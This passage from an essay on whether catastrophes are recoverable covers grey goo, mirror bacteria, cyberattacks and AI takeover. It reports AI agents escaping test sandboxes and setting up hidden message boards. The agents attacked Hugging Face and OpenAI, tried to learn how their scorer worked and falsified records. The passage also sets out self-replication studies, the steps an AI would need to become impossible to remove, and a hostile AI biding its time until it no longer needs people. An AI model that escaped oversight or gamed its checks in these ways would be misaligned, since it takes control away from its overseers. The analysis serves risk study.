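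His most worrying numbers come from a variant he called "grey dust", in which airborne replicators feed on gases in the atmosphere and run on sunlight. After 1.85 days, the descendants of one machine would block 1% of the light, roughly the smallest change that instruments of the time could detect. About three and a half hours later, they would block all of it. Growth would then slow sharply because the machines would shade one another. A fleet of defensive machines released from a million sites could drag microscopic nets through the whole atmosphere in about a day. The darkness might be a recoverable disaster if such a fleet had been stockpiled, but could end agriculture if it had not.

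Freitas's conclusion that vigilant monitoring would allow early detection depends on these preparations. It also concerns machines that convert living matter, which is harder than killing it. An average temperature of 27°C would be a catastrophe even if no replicators were left at the end. Freitas acknowledges a related problem with malicious attacks, in which the machines first multiply in secret and then stop copying themselves to concentrate on destruction. In the first phase, defenders can prepare in advance, don't have to copy themselves, and need fewer resources to break a complex machine than an attacker needs to build one. Once the second phase begins, only the preparation still helps them fully.

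### Relinquishment and its critics

Joy proposed "relinquishment", a decision not to pursue research on self-replicating technologies. The inventor Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that their development was inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle argued that a ban would increase the danger. They expected a ban to fail and thought it would mostly slow down responsible groups who might otherwise develop defences. Joy had already objected that a planet-wide shield of defensive nanorobots would itself be too dangerous.

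This dispute depends on what a ban would cover. In his 2000 paper, Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments to build artificial replicators that forage for themselves, but he exempted computer simulations and wanted work on defences to continue. A ban on all nanotechnology would require companies and governments to give up medicines, materials and weapons, so many would have reason to cheat. They would give up far less under a ban on foraging machines if nobody needs them to make anything useful.

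Drexler came to hold that nanoscale manufacturing does not require autonomous self-replicating machines. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which he published with Chris Phoenix in 2004, proposes a stationary factory that depends on outside supplies of power, materials and instructions (Institute of Physics, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths*, 2004). Such a factory could make parts for another factory, so production could still grow exponentially, but a machine cut off from its supplies would stop. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) described non-replicating systems as simpler and more efficient, and complained that fear of grey goo had distracted people from serious issues such as strategic competition.

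The title of the press release is overstated. Phoenix and Drexler did not show that runaway replicators are impossible, and the release describes them as theoretically possible under the laws of physics. Their argument suggests that an accident is much less likely, since manufacturers would have no reason to add the foraging equipment. It does not apply to someone who adds the equipment on purpose, and Phoenix and Drexler worried more about deliberate misuse.

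Misuse of nanotechnology need not involve replicators. In the 2000 mailing-list discussion *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, one contributor expected that its first important products in war would be jet fighters made of diamond-like material, followed by mass launches of cheaply grown nuclear weapons. Humanity would have to survive that arms race before anyone could "dust the biosphere". On this view, even if Freitas is right about every limit on ecophagy, nanotechnology could still cause a catastrophe, but it would be a war, and the prospects of recovery would be those of a war.

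### Whether anyone could build one

All these calculations assume that assemblers are possible. The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, denied that they are. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between Smalley and Drexler.

Smalley had objected that controlling every atom in a reaction would take more mechanical "fingers" than the tiny space could hold, and that atoms would stick to the fingers instead of going where they should. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would hold whole reactive molecules and bring them together in the right position, much as enzymes do, and the atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours without further help.

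Smalley argued that the comparison with enzymes led to a dilemma. Enzymes work in water and cannot make much beyond "the meat and bone of biology", so they cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. A replicator that used them would be a water-based life form with many weaknesses, while one that did without water would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries. Drexler replied that the necessary chemistry was "machine-phase", in which conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together instead of a liquid, and precise positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but said that it would usually be the wrong one. He thought very few reactions would work reliably.

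Neither Drexler nor Smalley could point to an experiment that settled the matter. Drexler relied on calculations from known physics, and Smalley on chemists' experience of how reactions go wrong. Smalley's dilemma is still a useful guide to the risk because it separates replicators that need water from those that don't. Bacteria show that water-based replicators can exist, but these need particular food and conditions. Grey goo would have to be tougher than any living thing and able to consume a wider range of materials, and nobody has demonstrated a replicator like that.

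As of 2026, no laboratory had publicly shown an assembler of the kind Drexler described, let alone one that finds its own materials. Physicists have been able to move single atoms with the tip of a microscope since 1989, but the tip works slowly, on a carefully prepared surface, and it can't build another microscope. Progress has been faster in the water-based chemistry that Smalley distinguished from Drexler's dry kind. Researchers fold DNA into tiny structures and design proteins that do not occur in nature, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to work on designing proteins by computer and predicting their shapes with AI. Drexler had named protein engineering as one route towards assemblers, but these advances have not yet produced the dry, general-purpose chemistry that grey goo would need.

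### What advanced AI could add

AI might speed up the development of self-replicating machines. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a highly capable AI that orders custom-made proteins from commercial laboratories and persuades an unwitting person to combine them. The result is a simple molecular factory, which builds better machines until it can make diamond-like "bacteria" that live on sunlight and air. These closely resemble Freitas's grey dust.

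The scenario depends on how much of the work can be done by reasoning alone. A system that could predict chemical reactions accurately might skip years of failed designs. But if Smalley was right that few reactions work reliably, a more intelligent system would only discover this sooner. If its predictions are slightly wrong, the AI would need to run experiments, which take time and equipment and give people a chance to notice. Freitas thought that building replicators able to consume the biosphere would require a long, deliberate effort. An AI could speed up that effort, and could also undertake it in pursuit of its own goals.

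Robots that build robots are a less exotic kind of replicator. They need no new chemistry, only machines that can do the work of miners, builders, technicians and lorry drivers. They would be far slower than Drexler's assemblers. If a complex of robot factories doubled every year, twenty doublings would take 20 years, compared with five and a half hours for his replicator. Factories are large, easy to find and hard to move, so an army could bomb one at any time in those 20 years. But owners and governments would probably be pleased with the growth, and by the time they regretted it, the factories might be making weapons to defend themselves.

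#### Could a hostile AI do without people?

Robot industry also matters to a dispute about AI takeover. An AI runs on chips, which wear out, and on electricity from power stations that people maintain. If it killed or disabled the people, it would begin to lose the hardware and power it needs. Suppose 10% of its chips fail each year and it cannot replace them. After ten years it would have 35% left, and after twenty years 12%. Copying its software wouldn't help, because the copies would run on the same ageing hardware.

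Those who regard dependence on chips as a serious obstacle to self-replicating machines emphasise how much of the economy is needed to make a chip. The most advanced chip factories use lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make, and ASML relies on thousands of suppliers that have suppliers of their own. Freitas describes a similar problem for nanorobots, which he calls "materials closure". A replicator has to obtain every chemical element in its design, and a shortage of any one of them slows replication. Similarly, a robot industry that makes 99% of its components but has to buy its chips will stop when the chips run out.

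The opposing side points out that today's industry serves eight billion people, and an AI would need only a small part of it. It could live for years on stockpiles and on parts from machines it did not need. Older kinds of chip, which are easier to make, might be enough. It also would not have to replace every chip that failed. If 10% of its chips failed each year and it could make new ones equal to 5% of the original stock, the total would settle at half the original instead of falling to zero. With a few billion robots as capable as people, it could almost certainly run its own industry. It is uncertain whether it could manage with far fewer, or use some form of nanotechnology to make computing hardware without the long supply chain.

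So the two sides disagree mainly about *when* an AI could do without people. If an AI that still depended on human industry caused human extinction, it would decay afterwards, but humanity could not recover. If it seized power but left survivors, they could recover by refusing to work for it or by outlasting it. A capable AI could foresee this and cooperate until its robots made people unnecessary. Its present need for human workers is therefore good evidence against an early attack by an AI that plans ahead, but much weaker evidence about what would happen once that need had gone.

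Freitas's grey goo replicators have to digest the whole biosphere, but a hostile AI that wanted to remove human opposition could ignore forests and soil microbes. The limits on ecophagy are therefore weak evidence about how hard a takeover would be.

### Mirror bacteria

The closest living comparison to a self-replicating machine is a *mirror bacterium*, which does not exist yet. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known organisms use the same hand for each of the main kinds. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite hand throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create mirror life, warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria could be exceptionally dangerous.

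Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria both recognise their targets largely by shape. The scientists feared that mirror bacteria would escape much of this control, infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with few natural enemies. The removal rate of ordinary bacteria rises with their numbers, but that of mirror bacteria might not.

Mirror bacteria would be less formidable than grey goo in other ways. They would be water-based, with the weaknesses that Smalley expected, and much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat would have the wrong handedness for them, so their growth might be slow or patchy. But a slow replicator can still do permanent harm if nothing removes it. Mirror bacteria could do this without consuming the biosphere if they settled in soil and water worldwide and kept infecting whatever lived there.

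The evidence is indirect, since nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one. The scientists expected that creating one would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody attempt it, and that funders not support it, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. A series of scientific meetings in 2025 discussed which research to restrict, since some mirror-image molecules are harmless and may make useful drugs. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, but neither its recommendation nor the scientists' is binding on laboratories.

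Like Freitas's moratorium on foraging machines, the proposal covers one dangerous step and allows the surrounding research to continue. Its supporters have an advantage that Joy lacked, because many of the people it would restrict were among the first to ask for it. AI could weaken that advantage by improving design tools. If better tools reduced the skill and money needed, agreement among a few specialist laboratories would no longer be enough.

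### The five questions applied to replicators

Complete ecophagy would leave no survivors, so recovery would depend on stopping it early. Long-term survival is harder to judge for mirror bacteria. People might survive in filtered buildings or in places the bacteria had not reached, but a community that can never safely go outside may not last for many generations. An expanding robot industry would not necessarily kill anyone unless somebody directed it to or it took the land and energy that people depend on.

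*Knowledge and resources.* Libraries would survive most of these scenarios, but living things might not, and survivors can't rebuild a forest or a fishery from instructions. Grey goo would be unusually destructive because it consumes the living matter an ecosystem needs to regrow. If people halted a slow outbreak, the remaining plants would help ecosystems recover. Freitas estimated that replicators would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year to outpace natural regrowth.

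Replicators differ most from other physical disasters in how hard the cause is to stop. The dust from an asteroid strike settles whether or not anyone acts, but survivors of a replicator release have to find nearly every machine or cell, because a single one they miss can start the process again. The owner of a factory of the kind Phoenix and Drexler proposed can easily stop it by cutting off its supplies. People can also stop a robot industry as long as it depends on some essential part that they control.

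People would easily recognise the harm, but perhaps too late. With grey dust, darkness would follow the first detectable dimming by only three and a half hours. To address this, Freitas proposed constant infrared monitoring from satellites and direct sampling of land, sea and air. Everybody can see robot factories, but few may regard their growth as a threat.

Recovery requires both the wish to reverse a change and the means to do so. Hardly anyone would want to keep grey goo or a mirror-life epidemic, so the chance of recovery, Q, would depend on the means. For the same replicator, Q could be quite high if defences existed before its release and close to zero if they did not. With robot industry, the wish is also uncertain. If robots supplied most of the world's food and goods, people might not vote to shut them down, because doing so would cause hardship and they might no longer know how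 to run the farms and factories themselves.

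## Digital attacks, loss of infrastructure and rebuilding

The victims of a digital attack can often restore their data from a backup, which is impossible with a destroyed forest. Engineers can wipe an infected machine, reinstall its software and fix the weakness that let the attacker in. If the hardware no longer works, they can buy more. Digital attacks usually kill few people directly, so the engineers are still there to do the work.

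In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, Grey and Segerie (2025) class cyberattacks that cripple a country's financial system or infrastructure as catastrophic rather than existential. They write that catastrophic risks "generally don't prevent eventual recovery or adaptation". An attack might be an exception if it destroyed the means of repair, left in place an attacker that nobody could remove, or gave the attacker access to weapons.

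### NotPetya and outside help

On 27 June 2017, hackers working for Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that spread from a Ukrainian accounting package to companies around the world and scrambled the data on the computers it infected. The US government estimated the damage at about $10 billion, more than any earlier cyberattack had caused. The shipping company Maersk, which had close to a fifth of the world's container capacity, had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. Its staff did this in ten days while handling cargo by hand. The attack cost the company up to $300 million.

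Maersk's recovery from NotPetya nearly took much longer, because the attack wiped almost every copy of the directory that controlled who could log in to the company's network. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that the only surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline before the attack, and that employees flew the drive holding it to Britain.

The company also recovered quickly because most of the world's infrastructure still worked. It could buy thousands of computers, its staff could fly, and the power and telephone networks were running. An attack that disabled those services everywhere would leave nobody unaffected to send help. NotPetya is good evidence that a company or a country can recover from a digital attack, but weaker evidence that the whole world could.

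### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, and the models had fewer safeguards than its public products. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access.

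In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden code. Before the incident, 198 of its 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found an unintended way to leave messages for one another, shared methods of reaching the internet, and began attacking outside systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

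The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many already had the right code but believed the scorer would reject it because they had cheated to get it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site, though on 16 July it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. The agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Between 13 and 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full administrator access to a research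 cluster.

Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing its credentials within days. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on 19 July, linked them to the attack on Hugging Face the next day, and then quarantined the research model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. However, the attack had already wound down on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. The defenders' response therefore doesn't fully explain why the attack stopped.

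This event was recoverable by any ordinary standard, and OpenAI had several chances to prevent it. In late May, one of its teams noticed the agents' message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on duty decided not to stop the evaluation. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using for messages, which wiped the board. The agents had a new board running by 8 July, because they still had a reason to want one and some means of building it.

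The most important limit on the damage was that the agents ran on OpenAI's computers. Neither company's account describes a copy of the model running elsewhere, so OpenAI could end the incident by stopping its own machines. (The evidence for the last week is thinner. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so the public account of the later intrusion into OpenAI's network comes from OpenAI alone.)

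### What AI adds to a cyberattack

The agents found flaws that the software's makers did not know about and combined them to move from one system to another. They divided up the work, shared discoveries and kept going for days. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including some that anyone can download, to be similarly capable soon. In September 2026 it gave its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the highest cyber rating in its safety policy. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

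These agents worked under unusual conditions. When OpenAI reran the evaluation with the instructions and software used in its public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Some of the original agents read the message board and refused to join in. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but a criminal or a government could remove the safeguards. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considered criminals with AI tools a more pressing danger than AI acting on its own.

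Defenders can also use AI. Hugging Face used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Its staff then used a model they could run themselves.

An attacker's skill at breaking into computers affects how hard an attack is to prevent more than how hard it is to recover from. No hacker can remotely reach an unplugged backup disk in a locked cupboard, and a technician can close a circuit breaker by hand. An attack would have to do more than defeat computer security to cause permanent harm.

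### A long loss of electricity and industry

Electricity is the obvious weak point, because water pumps, hospitals and factories depend on it, as do most of the tools people would use to repair everything else. To cause an unrecoverable collapse by cutting power, attackers would have to black out most of the world at about the same time. They would also have to destroy equipment, since operators can restart a grid that has only been switched off. The outage would have to outlast stocks of fuel, food and medicine, and the damage would have to stop people from ever rebuilding the factories that make spare parts.

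Cyberattacks have caused blackouts, but only local ones. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian power companies. Staff drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within six hours. A worldwide attack would be much harder because grids use different equipment and software, although an AI that could study many systems at once might make it easier.

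In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending it harmful commands, which showed that software can break heavy machinery. Losing large transformers would be worse because they are hard to replace. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, manufacturers build many of them to order, and buyers in the mid-2020s often waited two years or more. Nobody has shown that a digital attack could destroy thousands of them at once, and mechanical protection would save some.

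Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about 11 months for power, even with help from the mainland United States. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that nearly 3,000 more people than usual died in the six months after the storm, from all its effects. In April 2025, a technical failure cut off almost all electricity in Spain and Portugal. Operators restored most of it by the next morning, partly with power from France and Morocco.

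The hardest condition to meet is that factories never reopen, which has no precedent. A few working hydroelectric stations could power workshops, which could repair more stations. But hunger and disorder might scatter or kill skilled workers before the repairs had gone far.

Even a worldwide blackout would be unlikely to cause permanent collapse through damage to machines alone. The number of people it killed and the skills lost with them would matter more.

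### AI copies that nobody can remove

An attack that leaves self-copying AI behind poses a different problem, because the AI could attack systems again after engineers repair them. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) explains that shutting down one infected computer would not be enough if working copies existed elsewhere.

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two AI systems access to their own files and told them to replicate themselves on the same device (*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, 2024). A trial succeeded if the system left a separate, working copy running. The system built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model succeeded in nine of ten trials, and the one built on Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in five. In one failed trial, a system shut down its own model by mistake.

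A follow-up study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), found that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves without human help. The smallest successful model had 14 billion parameters, or weights, and could run on a personal computer. The researchers mainly used models whose weights anyone can download. An agent built on a company's closed model could copy its surrounding software, but the copy would stop working if the company switched off the model's servers.

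The Fudan systems did not have to break into a well-defended computer. In May 2026, Palisade Research added hacking to the test in *Language models can autonomously hack*. An agent had to get into another machine on a network, transfer a model's weights and start a working copy. The closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI copied a Qwen model instead of themselves.

| Model directing the attack | Model copied | Successful attempts |
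|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 81% |

Within a year, the best result for Anthropic's models in the self-replication test rose from 6% to 81%. But according to Live Science, the researchers told the agents to replicate and gave them deliberately weak targets. The test therefore measured whether the agents could copy themselves under favourable conditions, not whether they would choose to do so.

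These rates give a rough idea of what a spreading population would need. If each copy makes *a* attempts before defenders remove it, and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, it leaves

a × s

new copies on average. The population tends to grow if this number is above 1 and to die out if it is below 1. At a success rate of 33%, each copy would need more than three attempts. At 6%, it would need at least 17. Real targets would usually be harder, which lowers *s*, but an AI that hid well would have time for more attempts. Claude's 81% applies only to the first step, because the copy it launched was a Qwen model that would have to continue with Qwen's abilities.

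The size of AI models also makes it harder for them to spread. One of the copied weight files was about 119 gigabytes, which would take about 16 minutes to send over a one-gigabit connection. Security experts told Live Science that such transfers would look suspicious on a monitored network, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too much computing power to spread this way. Smaller models are easier to hide and can run on many more machines, so this protection weakens as small models improve.

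Copying itself is also only part of what an AI would need to do to survive. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a proposed benchmark, grades an AI's ability to replicate separately from its ability to persist. To become impossible to remove, an AI would have to complete several further steps, for which there is much less evidence.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Start a copy on an accessible machine | Both Fudan studies, with researchers supplying the machines |
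| Break into another machine and start a copy there | Palisade's test, on deliberately weak targets |
| Take a leading model's weights from its developer | No publicly confirmed case of an AI doing this, though OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster |
| Obtain computing power and money | Live Science mentions an experimental agent that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission |
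| Survive a worldwide effort to remove it | No demonstration by an AI |

Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, warns in Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that a rogue AI may soon be impossible to switch off because it could copy itself to thousands of computers around the world. Palisade's test supports part of this, since a copy made further copies, but no one in the test was trying to stop the AI.

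Ordinary malware can last for years without preventing recovery. The Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers several years later. An AI that repeatedly found new ways into computers would be far more disruptive. But its copies would need electricity and suitable chips, and people could shut down data centres and reopen them one at a time. Doing so might cost trillions of dollars and cause some deaths, which could make governments hesitate until the AI had gained other ways to protect itself.

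### Access to weapons

A digital attacker could use weapons and other physical systems to cause harm that no software repair could undo. The attacker would have to gain control of these systems or deceive the people who controlled them, then kill so many people that the survivors could not recover.

A false warning might be enough to start a nuclear war. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The incident is evidence that faulty digital information can reach the people who decide about nuclear war, and that a person can keep it from being acted on. In November 2024, the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

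The dispute over biological weapons is about how much practical skill an attacker needs. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety tests give too much weight to tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by practice that is hard to write down. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. His success shows that written instructions can sometimes replace training. His case is weaker evidence about viruses, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to make an effective anthrax weapon in the 1990s despite having money and trained scientists.

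A successful attack could still fall far short of causing extinction. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined whether an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, a pathogen or deliberate changes to the climate. Exploding every nuclear weapon in the world would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Changing the climate looked more capable of killing everyone, if an AI could secretly make enough of certain very powerful greenhouse gases. A RAND scientist presents the argument for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

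The RAND researchers identified four things an AI would need to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control over important physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. There is some evidence of deception. OpenAI's agents experimented with falsifying their own records, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. But the agents were trying to fool a test scorer, and nobody has shown an AI that could maintain its own hardware for long.

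RAND's conclusion that extinction would be very difficult is convincing for weapons that leave scattered survivors. But an AI might cause extinction as a side effect, and permanent loss doesn't require extinction. The 800,000 survivors of the pathogen would still have to rebuild, and an AI whose only goal was control could stop attacking once they were too weak to resist.

### Whether survivors could rebuild

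In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) examined catastrophes that killed 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people, the last two of which also damaged infrastructure and the climate. She thought extinction within roughly a generation was unlikely in every case, though she was less confident about the most severe one. Survivors would find food meant for far more people, which would give them time to learn to farm, fish or hunt.

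They would also live in many separate groups. Suppose the 800,000 formed 1,600 groups of 500, and each had a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates were independent, about 16 groups would survive on average, and the chance of losing all of them would be roughly one in ten million. But a severe winter or a lingering disease could kill many groups, so the true chance of losing them all could be much higher.

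The grace period would also depend on how people died. A fast pandemic might leave warehouses full, but people who starved because the lorries had stopped would have eaten the stocks first. A digital collapse would probably resemble the second case, so survivors might find little food left.

#### Farming without industry

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) estimates how far maize, rice, soya and wheat yields would fall if the world lost its electrical infrastructure. It uses a statistical model of how yields depend on fertiliser, pesticides, machinery and other conditions. In the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining supplies, yields would fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once those supplies ran out, yields would be 35% to 48% lower than before the loss. Parts of Europe, Asia and the Americas could lose up to 75%, while most African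 countries, where farmers use fewer industrial inputs, would lose less.

Most of this loss would come from shortages of supplies that depend on electricity and industry. American crop farms got only about 20% of their energy from electricity in 2012, according to *Critical Risk Indicators (CRIs) for the electric power grid* (2021), although irrigated farms depend on it heavily. Farms also need diesel and fertiliser, which come from industries that need power.

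Halving the world's harvest would not necessarily starve half of humanity, because people could in theory replace most of the lost food by eating crops that now feed animals or become fuel. Emily Cassidy and colleagues estimated in 2013 that people eat only about 55% of the world's crop calories directly. But somebody would have to move the grain to cities despite disrupted fuel supplies, and farmers might stop selling if money no longer worked.

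*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines the opposite disaster, in which all crops fail but infrastructure survives. The United States could draw on its large food reserves while its industries expanded production of alternative foods. Each study deliberately isolates one failure. If an attack destroyed infrastructure and a nuclear war also darkened the sky, farmers would lose their harvests and factories could not make the substitutes.

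These yields are less alarming for long-term recovery than for people alive at the time. Billions could die before the population fell to a few hundred million, but those survivors would need far less food than today's population and could choose the best land.

#### Knowledge, metals and fuel

Recovery requires rebuilding as well as survival, and Haydn Belfield (2023) considers both in *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk*. Ord is optimistic about rebuilding in *The Precipice*, noting that isolated peoples have established civilisation independently at least seven times. Survivors would have advantages over those peoples, including domesticated plants and animals, books, examples of working machines, and the knowledge that industrial society is possible. They would not need to smelt iron from ore if they could reforge it from railings.

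A digital catastrophe might damage stored knowledge more than other disasters would. Much technical information now exists mainly on computers, and disks can fail within years or decades. Paper libraries would preserve the principles of chemistry and engineering, but they are less reliable for the small tricks that make a particular factory work. Survivors could rediscover those tricks by trial and error if they had food and time to spare.

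The most serious material objection is Bostrom's worry about depleted fuel. Ord replies that abandoned mines would make the remaining coal easier to obtain than it was in the eighteenth century. One opencast mine in Wyoming produces several times as much coal in a year as all of Britain did in 1800. It uses enormous machines, but people with shovels could still work an exposed seam. Ord's reply becomes weaker as people burn more of the accessible coal. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), also thinks recovery would be likely even if 99% of people died. He is more worried about fuel than Ord is, and gives this as a reason to leave accessible coal in the ground.

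Industry could get heat and power from sources other than coal. Brazilian companies already make some of their iron with charcoal, and rivers can drive mills and generators. Relying on these sources might slow industrial growth without preventing it. A recovery that took a thousand years would still count as one on the time scale that Ord and MacAskill have in mind.

We have better historical evidence about rebuilding farming and cities than about rebuilding industry. Farming and cities arose independently several times, but the Industrial Revolution began only once, in a country with abundant coal, and then spread. So we can't tell from history whether another farming civilisation would be very likely to industrialise or whether the first one was lucky. Survivors would know what they were aiming for, which improves the odds by an unknown amount.

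Grey and Segerie cite Rodriguez for the claim that unrecoverable collapse is extremely unlikely. Her 2020 essay is mainly about extinction in the decades after a collapse, so it supports only part of that claim. The case for eventual rebuilding depends more on arguments like those of Ord and MacAskill, which are plausible but haven't been tested against a comparable collapse.

#### Local collapses and worldwide ones

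Past recoveries happened while other societies were still functioning. When Roman rule ended in western Europe, scholars in Constantinople, and later in the Islamic world, preserved much of the learning that the West had lost. MacAskill uses Hiroshima as an example of resilience, and some of its trams were running again three days after the atomic bomb. But the city could draw on the rest of Japan, and later on a growing world economy. The Black Death affected a much larger area and killed at least a third of Europe's population without ending civilisation there, but it left buildings, tools and fields intact.

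A worldwide collapse would leave no unaffected neighbours to help, though it would not make every region equally poor. Some islands and farming districts would probably keep more of their skills than others, and could help the rest later. This is a reason to maintain independent power supplies and local seed stores in many places. An attacker that could reach only connected systems might miss them.

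#### Rebuilding against an opponent

Most arguments for recovery assume that the cause of the disaster has gone. But a hostile AI might still be running when survivors start reconnecting power stations, and it could attack again or wait until they had rebuilt something it could use. OpenAI met the same problem on a small scale when it wiped a message board and its agents replaced it. A surviving AI would also undermine the reassuring calculation about the 1,600 groups, because it could search for them one after another.

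An AI that brought down the power grid would also cut off most of the computers it could run on, so it would be hard to keep many copies running through a long blackout. Solar panels or captured power stations might keep some machines working, but survivors living without computers could outlast the AI unless it had robots to replace its chips.

Outlasting the AI would mean living without digital technology for a long time. After a generation of avoiding computers, people would have lost many of the skills needed to inspect them, but they would still have to decide when it was safe to switch the networks back on.

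## Gradual loss of human influence over culture and institutions

People could also lose the skills to live without computers even if nobody attacked anything and every network kept working. If AI does a job more cheaply, a company, newspaper or ministry has its own reason to hand that job over. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that many such decisions could together cause humanity to lose its influence over its own civilisation.

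### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems explicitly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and implicitly through their work. For example, a government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its citizens educated and healthy, even if its leaders don't care about them.

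The economy is the clearest example. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national output has gone to workers for more than a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI did the work instead, wages would shrink and companies would have less reason to serve ordinary consumers.

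When earlier machines took over particular tasks, workers moved to others. The argument assumes that AI will eventually do almost all tasks better or more cheaply than people. Anyone who thinks some important kinds of work will always need humans can reject the conclusion.

Competition rewards the companies and countries that hand the most decisions to AI. A company whose managers check every decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide, and a country with a human army may fear one with an automated army. Expectations add to the pressure. If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer of them will train as translators, and employers who can't find translators will need AI.

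Kulveit and colleagues compare AI's effect on governments to that of oil. "Rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. Automated police and soldiers would remove another check on governments, because human ones can refuse to fire on a crowd.

The oil comparison has exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969 and has remained one, so a state's institutions matter as well as its source of income. But Norway still needs its people to work, fight and run the government, and AI might remove all three needs.

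Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another may only move the problem from one to the other. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, households could keep buying things, but citizens would depend on the state, which would no longer depend on them. Similarly, a state that protected people from harmful AI content would gain power over what they read.

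Dependence on the state doesn't always make people powerless. Many pensioners live largely on state payments and employers no longer need their labour, but politicians in most democracies work hard to please them because they vote. Votes might not be enough if nearly everyone were in the same position and the state no longer needed anybody's taxes.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

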